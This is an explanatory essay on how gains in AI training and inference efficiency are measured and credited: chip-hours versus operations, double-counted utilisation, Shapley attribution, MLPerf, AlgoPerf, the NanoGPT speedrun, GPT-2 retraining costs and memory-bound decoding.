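A gain measured in chip-hours depends on the chip used for the comparison. Training in 4-bit saves time on a B300 but not on an H100. Testing on a recent chip also makes old software look worse than it was. Dao wrote FlashAttention-2 for the A100, so comparing it with newer software on an H100 shows a larger gain than A100 users would have seen.

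Efficiency measured in dollars reflects every change in prices, including changes unrelated to technology, such as the recent rise in H100 rental prices. Over longer periods, better chips have made arithmetic cheaper. Epoch AI compared 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that peak speed per dollar of purchase price doubled every 2.46 years, or about 1.3× a year. For the processors that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, though the difference was not statistically significant.

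That trend uses peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out utilisation and the move to smaller number formats. An operation count leaves them out too. If a forecaster multiplies the 32-bit hardware trend by an operation saving, the forecast misses the gains from 8-bit training and better kernels and is too low.

### A 2024 estimate for retraining GPT-3

The size of a measured gain can depend heavily on the unit. A forum post from around early 2024 estimates that OpenAI could by then have trained a model about as good as GPT-3 with about 170 times fewer operations and 413 times less hardware. The post measures hardware in chip-hours adjusted for peak speed, counting one H100-hour as 7.9 V100-hours, so faster chips don't contribute to the 413×. The extra factor of 2.4 comes from higher utilisation and smaller number formats, which the post groups together as hardware efficiency.

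The method was to guess a range for each improvement, draw random values from the ranges and multiply them:

| Improvement since GPT-3 | Median guess | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Better Transformer design and training recipe | 2.5× | 1.25–6× |
| Mixture of experts | 2.5× | 1.25–5× (90%) |
| Unpublished innovations | 3.5× | 1.5–13× |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.0× | 1.5–4.5× |
| Better data | 2.2× | 1–6× |
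| Hardware efficiency | 2.5× | 1.7–3.3× |

Multiplying the medians directly gives 144× for operations and 361× for hardware, somewhat less than the simulation's medians. Over the four years since GPT-3, the post's totals amount to about 3.6× a year in operations and 4.5× a year in hardware.

The original run took 3.55 million V100-hours, equivalent to about 449,000 H100-hours when adjusted for peak speed. Dividing by 413 leaves about 1,090 H100-hours, or 52 minutes on a cluster of 1,264 H100s. The reduction in chip-hours, without adjusting for peak speed, is about 3,300×. If an H100-hour in 2024 cost twice as much as a V100-hour in 2020, the reduction in cost would be about 1,600×. The same set of assumptions can therefore yield reported gains of 170×, 413×, 1,600× and 3,300×.

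The assumptions are weak. Nobody had trained such a model, and the largest factor is for innovations that OpenAI had not published, inferred largely from how well OpenAI's models did against Google's. The post's author was not a machine-learning practitioner and found it a little suspicious that all the medians were so close together. At the time, the default settings in an Epoch AI forecasting model implied much lower figures over the same four years, 28× in operations and 93× in hardware. Better data has the smallest factor in the table, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* later argued that most software progress might come from data.

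The guess for hardware efficiency is easier to check. If the number format stayed at 16 bits, a gain of 2.5× would mean 49% utilisation. Meta's Llama 3.1 runs reached only about twice GPT-3's utilisation, but they used far more than the 1,264 chips assumed here.

### How one gain gets counted twice

A cluster's useful operations per second equal the number of chips × peak operations per second per chip (P) × utilisation (u), so effective compute already includes any rise in utilisation. Including the same rise in the "algorithmic" factor counts it twice.

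*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this error may lie behind Dario Amodei's guess that compute multipliers add up to about 4× a year. In the first of its two hypothetical examples, Anthropic trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. Exchanging data is harder in the larger cluster, so utilisation drops to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might call their work a 1.5× multiplier.

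To see what happens to the total, suppose the cluster grew from 1,000 chips to 2,000:

| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Useful arithmetic, in chips running at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| After the purchase | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| After the engineers' work | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |

Useful arithmetic doubled, but an analyst who multiplies the doubling in chips by a 1.5× algorithmic gain gets 3×. The analyst can include the 1.5× only by also including the earlier loss of utilisation, since 2 × 0.67 × 1.5 = 2. The essay favours leaving both out and saying that compute doubled while utilisation stayed the same.

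In the second example, Anthropic buys a new chip that supports a smaller number format, and its staff adapt the training method and kernels until the format works with little loss of quality. The price of a run falls by a factor of 1.3. An outsider would attribute this to hardware, because the new chip offers more peak operations per dollar. If the format doubles peak speed at the same price, utilisation measured against the new peak must have fallen to 65% of its old value, because 2 × 0.65 = 1.3. Someone who multiplies the 2× from the chip's specification sheet by the 1.3× from Anthropic's staff would claim a saving of 2.6×, twice the real one.

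It is uncertain whether Amodei made this mistake. The essay's evidence is a few sentences of his, and its author admits to having no experience training language models. Amodei was describing how much less money it takes to reach a given score, and a multiplier that includes systems speedups is suitable for that. The speedups are counted twice only if someone multiplies this figure by a growth rate for compute that already includes them, and the error then compounds with each year of the forecast.

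Two ways of combining the factors avoid double counting. The first multiplies the operations a run actually performed by the operation saving, which counts utilisation as part of compute. The second starts from chip-hours and peak speed, then multiplies by both the operation saving and the change in utilisation, which counts utilisation as part of efficiency. The 2024 forum post does the calculation both ways and gets the same total, but the share credited to better methods differs.

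### Last year's figure or what would have happened otherwise

The gain credited to the engineers in the first example depends on the baseline. They gained 1.5× compared with what the new cluster would have done without their work, but nothing compared with last year's figure, because utilisation was 60% both before and after the purchase.

Measurements of FlashAttention show the same difference. The share of peak speed reached by the best version for each chip rose by only about 3% from the A100 to the H100, but the rewrite made attention more than twice as fast as the old version would have been on the H100.

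Comparing utilisation with last year's is useful for extending a trend. New chips and larger clusters will keep causing problems, but utilisation will stay roughly flat as long as engineers keep solving them at the usual rate. A laboratory considering cuts to its kernel team needs to compare its current utilisation with the lower level it would have without those engineers.

The second baseline is harder to establish because it describes something that never happened. Without engineers who could make 2,000 chips run well, the company in the example might have stayed at 1,000. The baseline would then be 600 instead of 800, and the purchase and the engineering together would have produced a 2× gain, with no obvious way to divide the credit.

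The choice of baseline also affects how much credit an algorithmic change gets. Much of the research that Patel and Han say made larger training runs possible may show a gain only against the second baseline.

### Credit depends on the order

Even with one unit and one baseline, two improvements may not have separate values. Suppose a training run costs $100. A new algorithm alone reduces this to $50, systems work alone reduces it to $60, and the two together reduce it to $40.

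The savings from a new algorithm and faster kernels could overlap if both affect attention. For example, the algorithm might remove 50 units of attention work. Faster kernels alone would have saved 30 of those units, plus 10 units elsewhere. After the algorithm change, the kernels can save only the 10.

| Order | Gain from the algorithm | Gain from systems work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 100 / 50 = 2× | 50 / 40 = 1.25× | 2.5× |
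| Systems work first | 60 / 40 = 1.5× | 100 / 60 = 1.67× | 2.5× |

The algorithm is worth 2× if counted first and 1.5× if counted second, so multiplying the two stand-alone gains (2 × 1.67 = 3.33×) overstates the total. To allow for this, the 2024 estimate for GPT-3 uses a fixed order, and each gain is a guess that assumes the earlier ones are already in place. The resulting total is more realistic, but the individual factors depend on the order.

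A rule from game theory, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders. Because efficiency gains multiply, one averages their logarithms:

algorithm: exp((ln 2 + ln 1.5) / 2) = √(2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.73×

systems work: exp((ln 1.67 + ln 1.25) / 2) = √(1.67 × 1.25) ≈ 1.44×

These multiply to 2.5×, the actual total. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm gets 60% of the credit and the systems work 40%.

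The Shapley rule also works when two changes need each other. In the new chip example, neither the chip nor the software saves anything alone, but together they save 1.3×. If each change were credited with the gain measured when it was added, the second would get all the credit. The Shapley rule gives each √1.3, or about 1.14×.

The result of averaging over orders still depends on how one groups the contributions. Suppose the systems work in the first example consists of two changes, neither of which saves anything without the other. Counting them separately gives three items and six possible orders. In four of these, the algorithm comes before the systems work is complete and is credited with 2×. In the other two, it is credited with 1.5×. Its average rises from 1.73× to 1.82×, although the run itself has not changed. An analyst who lists many small kernel improvements and one large "architecture"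 item can therefore get a different division of credit from one who lists two broad categories.

The rule also requires many training runs. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, and measuring the training cost of each combination takes at least one run. Researchers usually rely on ablations instead, which measure each change only as if it were added last. In the example above, ablations would give 1.5× for the algorithm and 1.25× for the systems work, and the product, 1.88×, would be lower than the actual combined gain.

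### MLPerf Training: the model stays fixed

Public contests can measure one kind of gain by holding the other fixed. MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares how quickly computer systems train a given model to a given quality. Under the rules in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, entrants in the closed division must use the same model as the organisers' reference version, but they can choose their own chips, rewrite the software and adjust a few training settings, such as the batch size. The open division allows a different model.

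The closed division deliberately cancels gains from using fewer operations. If a submission reaches the target in fewer passes over the data than the reference needs with the same settings, MLCommons scales its time up to match the expected number of passes. For example, it would add 25% to the time of a submission that needed 8 passes instead of 10. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction*, which covers an older round, describes an automatic check for submissions that converge faster than the reference.

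Extra operations do count against an entrant, because the run takes longer if 4-bit training needs more tokens to reach the target. MLCommons (2026) reports that entrants in the June 2026 round (v6.0) used several different 4-bit recipes, and argues that the required accuracy makes their speeds comparable. The contest treats a smaller number format as a systems speedup, but any extra training it needs reduces the measured gain. This avoids having to decide whether a 4-bit model is still "the same" model.

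The November 2026 round (v6.1) has seven benchmarks, including DeepSeek-V3 and a new reinforcement learning test. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its new Vera Rubin chips were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as its GB300s, depending on the model. That comparison mixes a faster chip with the software NVIDIA had ready for each, so it measures P × u and can't separate P from u.

Results on the same chip are better evidence about software. The table shows times for the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, which covers only a small part of a full training run. The June time comes from NVIDIA (2026), the 256-chip result from Google, and the other November times from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, an article on a Chinese technology news site. Chip-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the time in minutes.

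| Round | Chips | Time in minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | 16,500 |
| November 2026 | 10,240 GB300 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| November 2026 | 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| November 2026 | 256 GB300 | 31.96 | 8,200 |
| November 2026 | 1,024 Vera Rubin | 4.14 | 4,200 |

Between June and November, NVIDIA's largest GB300 entry fell about 15%, from 16,500 chip-minutes to 14,100. Better software is the likely explanation, because the chip was the same and the cluster was larger, and a larger cluster normally makes each chip less efficient. MLCommons puts the random variation in such results at roughly 5% either way, even after averaging several runs, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

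The fastest entry's total chip-minutes were also among the highest. With ten times as many GB300s, NVIDIA finished 5.8 times as fast but used 72% more chip-minutes. Some of the increase comes from lower utilisation, and some may come from extra operations, since large clusters usually need larger batches, which can slow learning. MLPerf ranks entries by time, which is not one of the three units in the first table, so readers have to multiply by the number of chips to get chip-minutes.

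MLPerf can't provide a long record of software gains either, because it drops benchmarks as their models go out of date. The GPT-3 benchmark last appeared in v4.1. Its successor, Llama 3.1 405B, was still in the June 2026 round but isn't among the seven benchmarks for November.

### AlgoPerf: the chips and software stay fixed

AlgoPerf does the reverse. It fixes the model, the data, the chips, the software library and the tuning procedure, and lets entrants change little more than the optimiser. The score is the time taken to reach a target result on several tasks. Two winning optimisers, Distributed Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW, sped up training by about 30% and 10% compared with a carefully tuned baseline. Both gains are much smaller than the 2× that *Muon* reports over AdamW, although the tasks and baselines differ.

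The tuned baseline matters because a new optimiser can easily beat a poorly tuned old one. AlgoPerf also uses several tasks because the ranking of optimisers can change with the model. An entry must include its settings, or a procedure for finding them, because "AdamW" without settings is a family of methods and can't be timed.

AlgoPerf scores time on fixed hardware, so its unit is effectively chip-hours rather than operations. An optimiser that halves the number of steps but makes each step twice as slow gains nothing, and an entrant with a better method can lose because its implementation is inefficient. This is fair to users, who have to wait for every step, but it means that a contest about algorithms partly rewards good systems work.

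In the example of the run that costs 100, MLPerf would measure the drop to 60 and AlgoPerf the drop to 50. Neither would show that the two changes together reach 40 instead of 30. Measuring the combined effect requires a contest in which entrants can change the method and the kernels at once. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes as a race to a target loss on eight H100s.

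## What retraining GPT-2 shows

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants race to train a small version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Developers have also retrained the full-size GPT-2 since then, and their costs give a rough price history for a fixed level of performance. Both sources show large savings, but estimates of the contribution from systems speedups range from about 2× to 20×.

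### The race and its record

Entrants train a model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text from the same collection falls to 3.28. Everyone uses eight H100s, and the shortest time wins. Entrants can change the architecture, the optimiser, the training settings and the systems code (METR, 2026). The model may use only about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. A second track uses a larger model of about 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92.

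The race began in May 2024 with code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a run of that code on 10 billion tokens that took 90 minutes on eight A100s. The equivalent time on eight H100s was 45 minutes. By March 2026, according to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut that time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

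The record has fallen further since then. In its July note, METR counts 82 records up to April 2026 and puts the total speedup at 33×. Three students on a Yale course report in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) that they submitted a time of 81.2 seconds in May. In a June social media post, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had lowered the best time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That would make the total speedup about 35×, but the post does not establish that the organisers accepted the result.

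Official times are less exact than they look, because they do not all come from the same machine. An entrant runs the current record and then the new version on their own hardware, and the organisers subtract the difference from the official time. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on the entrant's machine. The new version took 86.22 seconds there, 0.52 seconds less than the old one, so the official time became 85.58 seconds.

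This method is necessary because run times vary more between machines than they do between most successive records. The Yale students measured 85.9 seconds on rented H100s for a version whose official time was about 82. But when Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) reran the early records on their own H100s for *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, they got almost exactly the published times. An error of a few percent would hardly change a 31-fold speedup, but it could account for all of a claimed 1% gain.

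### What the record holders changed

In April 2026, METR sorted the 77 records with the help of Claude Code, an AI programming tool, by the layer of the software each record changed, the depth of the idea and its origin. Early records mostly changed the architecture. Later entrants turned to attention and to dividing the work between chips, and more recently to optimisers and kernels.

Depth means how non-obvious an idea was. Moving to a new version of PyTorch counts as shallow, while the Muon optimiser counts as a breakthrough. Muon was developed during the race and has since been used to train very large models. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about 21× of the 31×. If these factors multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs produced only about 1.5×.

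METR attributes a 6.7× speedup to techniques that entrants imported from papers or software libraries, 3.0× to techniques they adapted, and 1.6× to techniques they invented. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. Early entrants were therefore mostly catching up with existing research, so the pace of their records is weak evidence of how fast new ideas arrive. Since January 2025, entrants have cut the time by another 57%, but no single contribution saved more than 8%.

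Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, in each case together with a human:

| System | What it changed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Distribution of work between chips, and the weighting of connections that skip layers | 1.3% |
| Locus | A fused kernel for calculating the loss | 0.9% |
| Aster | Memory access in kernels | 1.6% |
| Station | Learning-rate schedule, and shorter texts early in training | Not given |

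The percentages come from *Aster* (2026), which presents one of the four systems, so its makers had an interest in the comparison. Locus and Aster made pure systems speedups, Station changed the training recipe, and Hiverge did both. Station also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that humans had missed for months. METR rates none of the four as deep, but adds that recent human records look much the same. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts or how much compute lay behind each one, or how closely people directed the work. (METR has since used the race to compare the cost of improvements by humans and by agents.)

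Another version of the race ranks entries by how few training steps they need to reach the target loss, so systems work such as writing faster kernels does not improve the score. Entrants may change only the optimiser, schedules, starting values and a few settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked on this task for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 chip-hours, and lowered the best result by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

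### Sorting one summer's improvements

METR's layers do not separate algorithmic changes from systems speedups, because a change to attention can be a new design or a faster kernel. A contributor to the race tried to separate the two in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The post covers the period after July 2025, when the time fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. It sorts 16 changes into machine learning and engineering, and roughly estimates how many seconds each one saved. The estimates add up to 19 seconds for machine learning and 9 for engineering, so engineering produced about a third of the listed saving.

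The labels are debatable, as a few of the changes show:

| Change | Label | Saving | How it saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention windows that widen during training | Machine learning | 4 s | Early steps compare fewer pairs of tokens |
| Updating the first and last layers only every second step | Machine learning | 4 s | Chips exchange those layers' gradients half as often |
| Keeping more numbers in 16 bits | Machine learning | 0.5 s | Faster arithmetic, with a minimal rise in loss |
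| FlashAttention-3 | Engineering | 3 s | Faster kernel |
| A kernel for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose | Engineering | 1 s | Half the operations, because the result is symmetric |
| A different number of small weighting parameters | Engineering | 1.5 s | Unclear, possibly better memory access |

The second and third changes alter the training recipe, but they save time by reducing traffic and using a smaller number format. The matrix kernel is engineering, but it reduces the operations in one step of Muon. The usual formula would miss this saving because it does not count the optimiser. Reclassifying all three changes would raise engineering's share from 32% to 45%, or 12.5 of the 28 seconds.

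The gain in the last row is an accident of the hardware. The model had 64 adjustable numbers that weight its internal connections. The contributor found that training ran faster with 56 or 72, but could only guess why. The gain would probably not carry over to a different chip.

### Why the operation saving explains almost everything

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* avoided the problem of labels by comparing the fall in training time with the fall in operations. Hans Gundlach, who also led the experiments on LSTMs and small Transformers, used Claude and Codex to estimate how many tokens and operations each record needed. Operations fell almost as fast as training time. Over the whole competition, training became 31 times faster, with fewer operations contributing a factor of about 28 and everything else a factor of about 1.1. On the medium track, the gap between the two was wider,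 but operations were still a good guide to training time.

The AI-made estimates could contain errors, but a rough calculation supports them. The record that the Yale students set out to beat took about 1,480 training steps. In late 2025, each step processed 262,144 tokens. At that batch size, the run would use about 390 million tokens, 26 times fewer than Karpathy's 10 billion. Entrants have since varied the batch size during training, so the true number may differ. With model size roughly constant, training on 26 times fewer tokens takes roughly 26 times fewer operations, while training time fell 33-fold over the same period.

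A large systems gain was hardly possible in this race. As Gundlach points out, Karpathy's code already had fused kernels and FlashAttention. Training 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual formula. Eight A100s at peak speed could do 1.35 × 10¹⁹ in the 90 minutes the run took, so utilisation was about 55%. The same calculation gives about 35% for a 45-minute run on eight H100s. Even perfect utilisation would therefore have made the H100 run only 2.9 times as fast, unless entrants moved to 8-bit numbers.

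The 1.1× rise in useful operations per second between the first record and the last is also a net figure, because some algorithmic changes lower that speed. For their record, for example, the Yale students added a small correction after attention in six layers, which improved the loss enough to drop 30 of the 1,480 steps. Dropping the steps alone would have saved 1.64 seconds on their test machine but missed the target loss. With the correction, they met the target and saved 0.55 seconds. The correction needs very little arithmetic, but moving numbers in and out of memory for it used up two thirds of the time saved. As a result, operations fell by about 2% but training time fell by only 0.7%.

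*modded nanoGPT WR* also describes several failures of this kind. Starting with short texts and lengthening them during training should have saved about 3 seconds of attention arithmetic, but the compiler had to produce new kernels each time the length changed, which took longer than that. A different activation function made the run almost 10% slower, even after three attempts to improve its kernel.

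Systems work alone set some of the records. The seventh came purely from the PyTorch upgrade, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts at 9%. The twelfth adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention kernels, and gained 30%. Those two gains multiply to 1.4×, more than Gundlach's figure of 1.1× for the entire race. Part of the FlexAttention gain may come from doing fewer operations, because the tool lets a kernel skip pairs of tokens that the model doesn't need to compare. Engineers also seem to have kept recovering speed lost to other changes, which would explain the rest of the difference. Without their work the later records would have been slower, so 1.1× understates how much it helped the entrants.

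### What a 124-million-parameter model leaves out

The eight chips sit in one server, and the model fits easily on each of them. Nobody in the race has to split layers between chips, keep a pipeline full or recover from breakdowns in a cluster of thousands of chips. Systems engineers spend much of their effort on these problems in large runs, so the race gives almost no information about what such work is worth at the frontier. Like Patel and Han, Gundlach values many systems improvements mainly for making larger models possible.

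The race may also exaggerate algorithmic progress because entrants have tuned their settings to one model, one body of text and one target loss. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, says some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale, though in tests the gains were only slightly smaller with 1.5 billion parameters than with 124 million. The race can't show gains that depend on scale, like the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because the size of the model is fixed.

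Gundlach converts the speedrun's gain from 2019 to 2026 into an operation saving of 1.61× a year. His earlier experiments imply 1.58× a year at a similar scale for 2012 to 2023, and he calls the match suspiciously close. But the estimates disagree for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover. The experiments give a total gain of 2.85× for those years, while the speedrun's rate gives 6.77×. He suggests that over-tuning to the benchmark explains some of the difference, and that his experiments probably missed some inventions.

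### From OpenAI's 2019 run to Karpathy's copy

Systems speedups could have been much more important before 2024, when systems had more room for improvement. To estimate their size, Gundlach compared two training runs of the largest GPT-2 model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's run in 2019 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000. In 2024, Karpathy matched the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, for $672.

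This is a residual method. It divides the total fall in cost by the causes that one can estimate, and credits whatever remains to systems work. Gundlach starts from the higher cost:

total fall in cost = 50,000 / 672 ≈ 74×

He then estimates how much more peak speed a dollar bought in 2024. A Google TPU v3 device delivered 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour. For the H100 he uses 1,979 trillion at $3.44 an hour:

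hardware gain = (1,979 / 3.44) / (420 / 8) ≈ 11×

Karpathy's run also needed about a third of the operations, mainly because he trained on newer text and didn't repeat it. OpenAI's text collection was small, and the model went through it perhaps ten times. The remainder is

74 / (11 × 3) ≈ 2.25×

The hardware gain is about twice too large, because 1,979 trillion is the H100's speed with sparsity. With the ordinary 16-bit speed of 989 trillion, the calculation changes to

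hardware gain = (989 / 3.44) / (420 / 8) ≈ 5.5×

remainder = 74 / (5.5 × 3) ≈ 4.5×

The corrected estimate credits systems work with twice as much as Gundlach did. (With the lower cost of $43,000, the remainder is 3.9×.)

We can check this remainder by calculating the utilisation it implies. At $3.44 an hour, $672 buys 195 H100-hours. If Karpathy's model trained on a third of OpenAI's 100 billion tokens, it took about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, so its utilisation was about 45%. The same calculation for OpenAI's run gives 10–12%, depending on the cost used. A utilisation of 45% is normal for a well-tuned run, while 10–12% is low but possible, given that OpenAI reached only 20% with GPT-3 a year later. One reason to doubt the lower figure is that Google's TPUs tend to reach higher utilisation than graphics processors, according to a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

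The result depends heavily on how many times OpenAI repeated its training text, a number it never published. Gundlach mentions reports of 12, 20 and even 100 passes. He assumes 10, partly because 20 would leave a factor below 1× for systems work if the original cost was $43,000. With the corrected hardware figure, 20 passes would double the operation saving to 6× and leave a plausible 2.0× to 2.3× for systems work. The correction therefore raises the central estimate but also removes a reason for rejecting a lower one.

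The cost of the 2019 run is just as uncertain. Karpathy describes 32 TPU v3 "chips" at $8 an hour each, but Google charged that price for a device with four chips. The $43,000 figure is right if OpenAI used 32 devices, but if it used 32 single chips, the run cost less than $11,000 and the remainder shrinks to about 1×. Gundlach says that the prices and the number of passes could each easily be wrong by a factor of four. An error of that size could make the corrected remainder as low as 1.1× or as high as 18×, so this calculation alone can't answer the question.

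### Karpathy's 600-fold fall in cost

By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73. In his account, quoted in Willison (2026), the run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. Training GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of 600, or 2.5× a year. Karpathy took many of the latest improvements from the speedrun.

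Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses how the 600× might divide:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from systems speedups, which he calls "optimizations"
- 8× from better data

Byrnes gives a source only for the first factor, which comes from a trend of 30% a year in peak speed per dollar. The others reflect his general view of the field, and he offers them only to show that this view can fit Karpathy's numbers. But there is a good reason for his large data factor. CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, and Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, while OpenAI used web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

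The two Karpathy runs make it possible to test the split a little further. The 2024 run used 195 H100-hours and the 2026 run 24, so the chip-hours fell eightfold on the same chip. If utilisation stayed near 45%, all of that was an operation saving. Since the operations had already fallen threefold by 2024, the total saving is 24×. Hardware contributed 6.3× at the 2026 price of $3 an hour, and systems work the 3.9× from the corrected estimate:

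6.3 × 24 × 3.9 ≈ 590×

Byrnes guesses that algorithms and data together gave a 40× gain and systems work gave 2.5×. If OpenAI went through its text 20 times instead of ten, the calculation gives 48× and 2×, so his guess lies between the results for ten and 20 passes. The calculation assumes that HellaSwag and CORE set roughly the same standard.

Gundlach doubts that the text improved as much as Byrnes supposes. He thinks better text of the same length would have saved 2× to 4×, and that much of the remaining gain came from using a larger collection of text with less repetition. OpenAI could have done that in 2019 if it had known how. These gains all reduce the number of operations, so the disagreement doesn't affect the share of the gain credited to systems work.

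### Whitfill's 707× and the case for a larger share

An estimate by Parker Whitfill implies a much larger systems share. According to a footnote in METR's April note, Whitfill finds that training GPT-2 became 707 times as fast on fixed hardware between 2019 and 2026. This includes throughput gains from changes such as FlashAttention and a 16-bit number format. METR's July note instead describes the gain, given as about 700×, as a reduction in compute. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because neither FlashAttention nor the 16-bit format reduces the number of operations.

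Whitfill's operation saving is close to Gundlach's, at about 1.6–1.7× a year, or between 27× and 41× over seven years. Dividing 707 by these totals leaves 17× to 26× for everything else. If all of that came from systems speedups, they contributed almost as much as the operation saving. Some of it may have another source, since the yearly rate might not include all the gains from training on fresh text. Gundlach describes Whitfill's systems gains as substantial but smaller than the operation saving, which fits 17× better than 26×.

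An earlier version of Byrnes's essay also mentioned speedups of up to 20× from systems work. A commenter replied that the right figure was about 2×, because the utilisation of large runs varied by less than a factor of two between 2019 and 2025. Byrnes then restricted the 20× figure to cases where the first implementation was careless.

The table puts the estimates side by side. An asterisk marks figures calculated from the sources' numbers rather than taken from them.

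| Comparison | Total gain | Systems share |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, 2024–2026, same chips (Gundlach) | 31× in time | 1.1× |
| Utilisation of large runs, 2019–2025 (commenter) | – | About 2× |
| Full-size GPT-2, 2019–2024 (Gundlach) | 74× in cost* | 2.25× |
| The same, with the H100's speed corrected | 74× in cost* | 4.5×* |
| Full-size GPT-2, 2019–2026 (Byrnes) | 600× in cost | 2.5× |
| GPT-2 on fixed hardware, 2019–2026 (Whitfill) | 707× in time | 17–26×* |

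### Who gets the credit for a number format

Most of the disagreement between 2× and 20× probably comes from how each method treats new number formats. The A100 shows how large the effect can be. Its matrix units, working in 16-bit, are 16 times as fast as its general-purpose units in 32-bit. Suppose that a program from 2019 uses only the general-purpose units and reaches 40% of their peak, and a modern program reaches 50% of the matrix units' peak:

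| | Peak speed of the units used | Share of that peak | Useful operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 program | 19.5 trillion | 40% | 7.8 trillion |
| Modern program | 312 trillion | 50% | 156 trillion |

The training speedup from software is 20× if we compare how fast both programs run on the A100, but only 1.25× if we compare utilisation, measuring each program against the peak speed of the units it uses. The second method attributes the other factor of 16 to hardware, because the chip's specification sheet lists the higher speed. Whitfill's comparison uses the first method, while the commenter's utilisation figures and Gundlach's residual use the second.

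The format is a joint achievement of hardware and software. *gpt 2 from scratch*, a set of course notes, lists which generations of NVIDIA chips support which formats. The V100 was the first with matrix units for 16-bit numbers, and the A100 added a second 16-bit format, bfloat16, which is easier to train with. No NVIDIA chip had matrix units for bfloat16 in 2019, so software from that year couldn't have used them. Even on an A100, a program benefits from these units only if it calls them.

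The 20× figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to speed up old software on chips it already owns. The residual of roughly 2× to 4.5× is better for explaining why training GPT-2 became cheaper, because it counts the faster format only once, as part of the hardware. Mixing the two approaches overstates the total gain. If software made training 707 times as fast on fixed chips, and hardware separately became 6.3 times as cheap, the cost should have fallen about 4,500-fold. Karpathy's cost fell 600-fold. Differences in model size and target explain some of that gap, but counting the number format twice, as both software and hardware, could explain all of it.

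## Inference: when progress is measured by price

Researchers estimate progress in inference mostly from prices, because companies that serve AI models rarely say how much hardware an answer takes. In training, by contrast, anyone who retrains GPT-2 can publish the chip-hours used. Inference prices fall for many reasons, including serving methods that don't reduce the number of operations.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

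A model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding), because each token depends on those before it. KubeDojo's teaching module *GPU Memory Hierarchy and Bandwidth Math for LLM Inference* explains that a chip with more operations per second may do little to speed up long answers, because it spends most of decoding waiting for data from memory.

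A model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit format occupies 16 GB, which one H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read from memory. The chip must do this for every token it generates, although the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed. Reading a 2,000-token prompt could therefore take as little as 32 milliseconds, while writing an answer of the same length takes almost 10 seconds, even though both need about the same number of operations.

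The imbalance has grown over time. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, reports that peak speed grew roughly 60,000× over two decades, while memory speed grew 100×.

### Batching, paging and low-bit weights

Batching lets a chip serve many users each time it reads the parameters, but the chip still has to read every user's KV cache. If the cache takes 0.13 MB per token and each user has 2,000 tokens of context, the chip must read another 0.26 GB per user. The table shows the upper limits that memory speed sets in this example.

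| Users at once | Parameter format | Data read per step | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-bit | 16.3 GB | 206 | 206 |
| 100 | 16-bit | 42.2 GB | 7,900 | 79 |
| 1 | 4-bit | 4.3 GB | 790 | 790 |
| 100 | 4-bit | 30.2 GB | 11,100 | 111 |

Serving 100 users instead of one raises total output 38-fold, but each user waits longer for an answer. A provider can therefore lower its price per token simply by accepting slower replies.

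Storing the parameters in 4 bits makes decoding 3.8 times as fast for one user but only 1.4 times as fast for 100, because with 100 users most of the memory traffic comes from reading the cache. Unlike 4-bit training, this method doesn't require a chip with 4-bit arithmetic units, because the chip can convert the parameters back to 16 bits after reading them, when its arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

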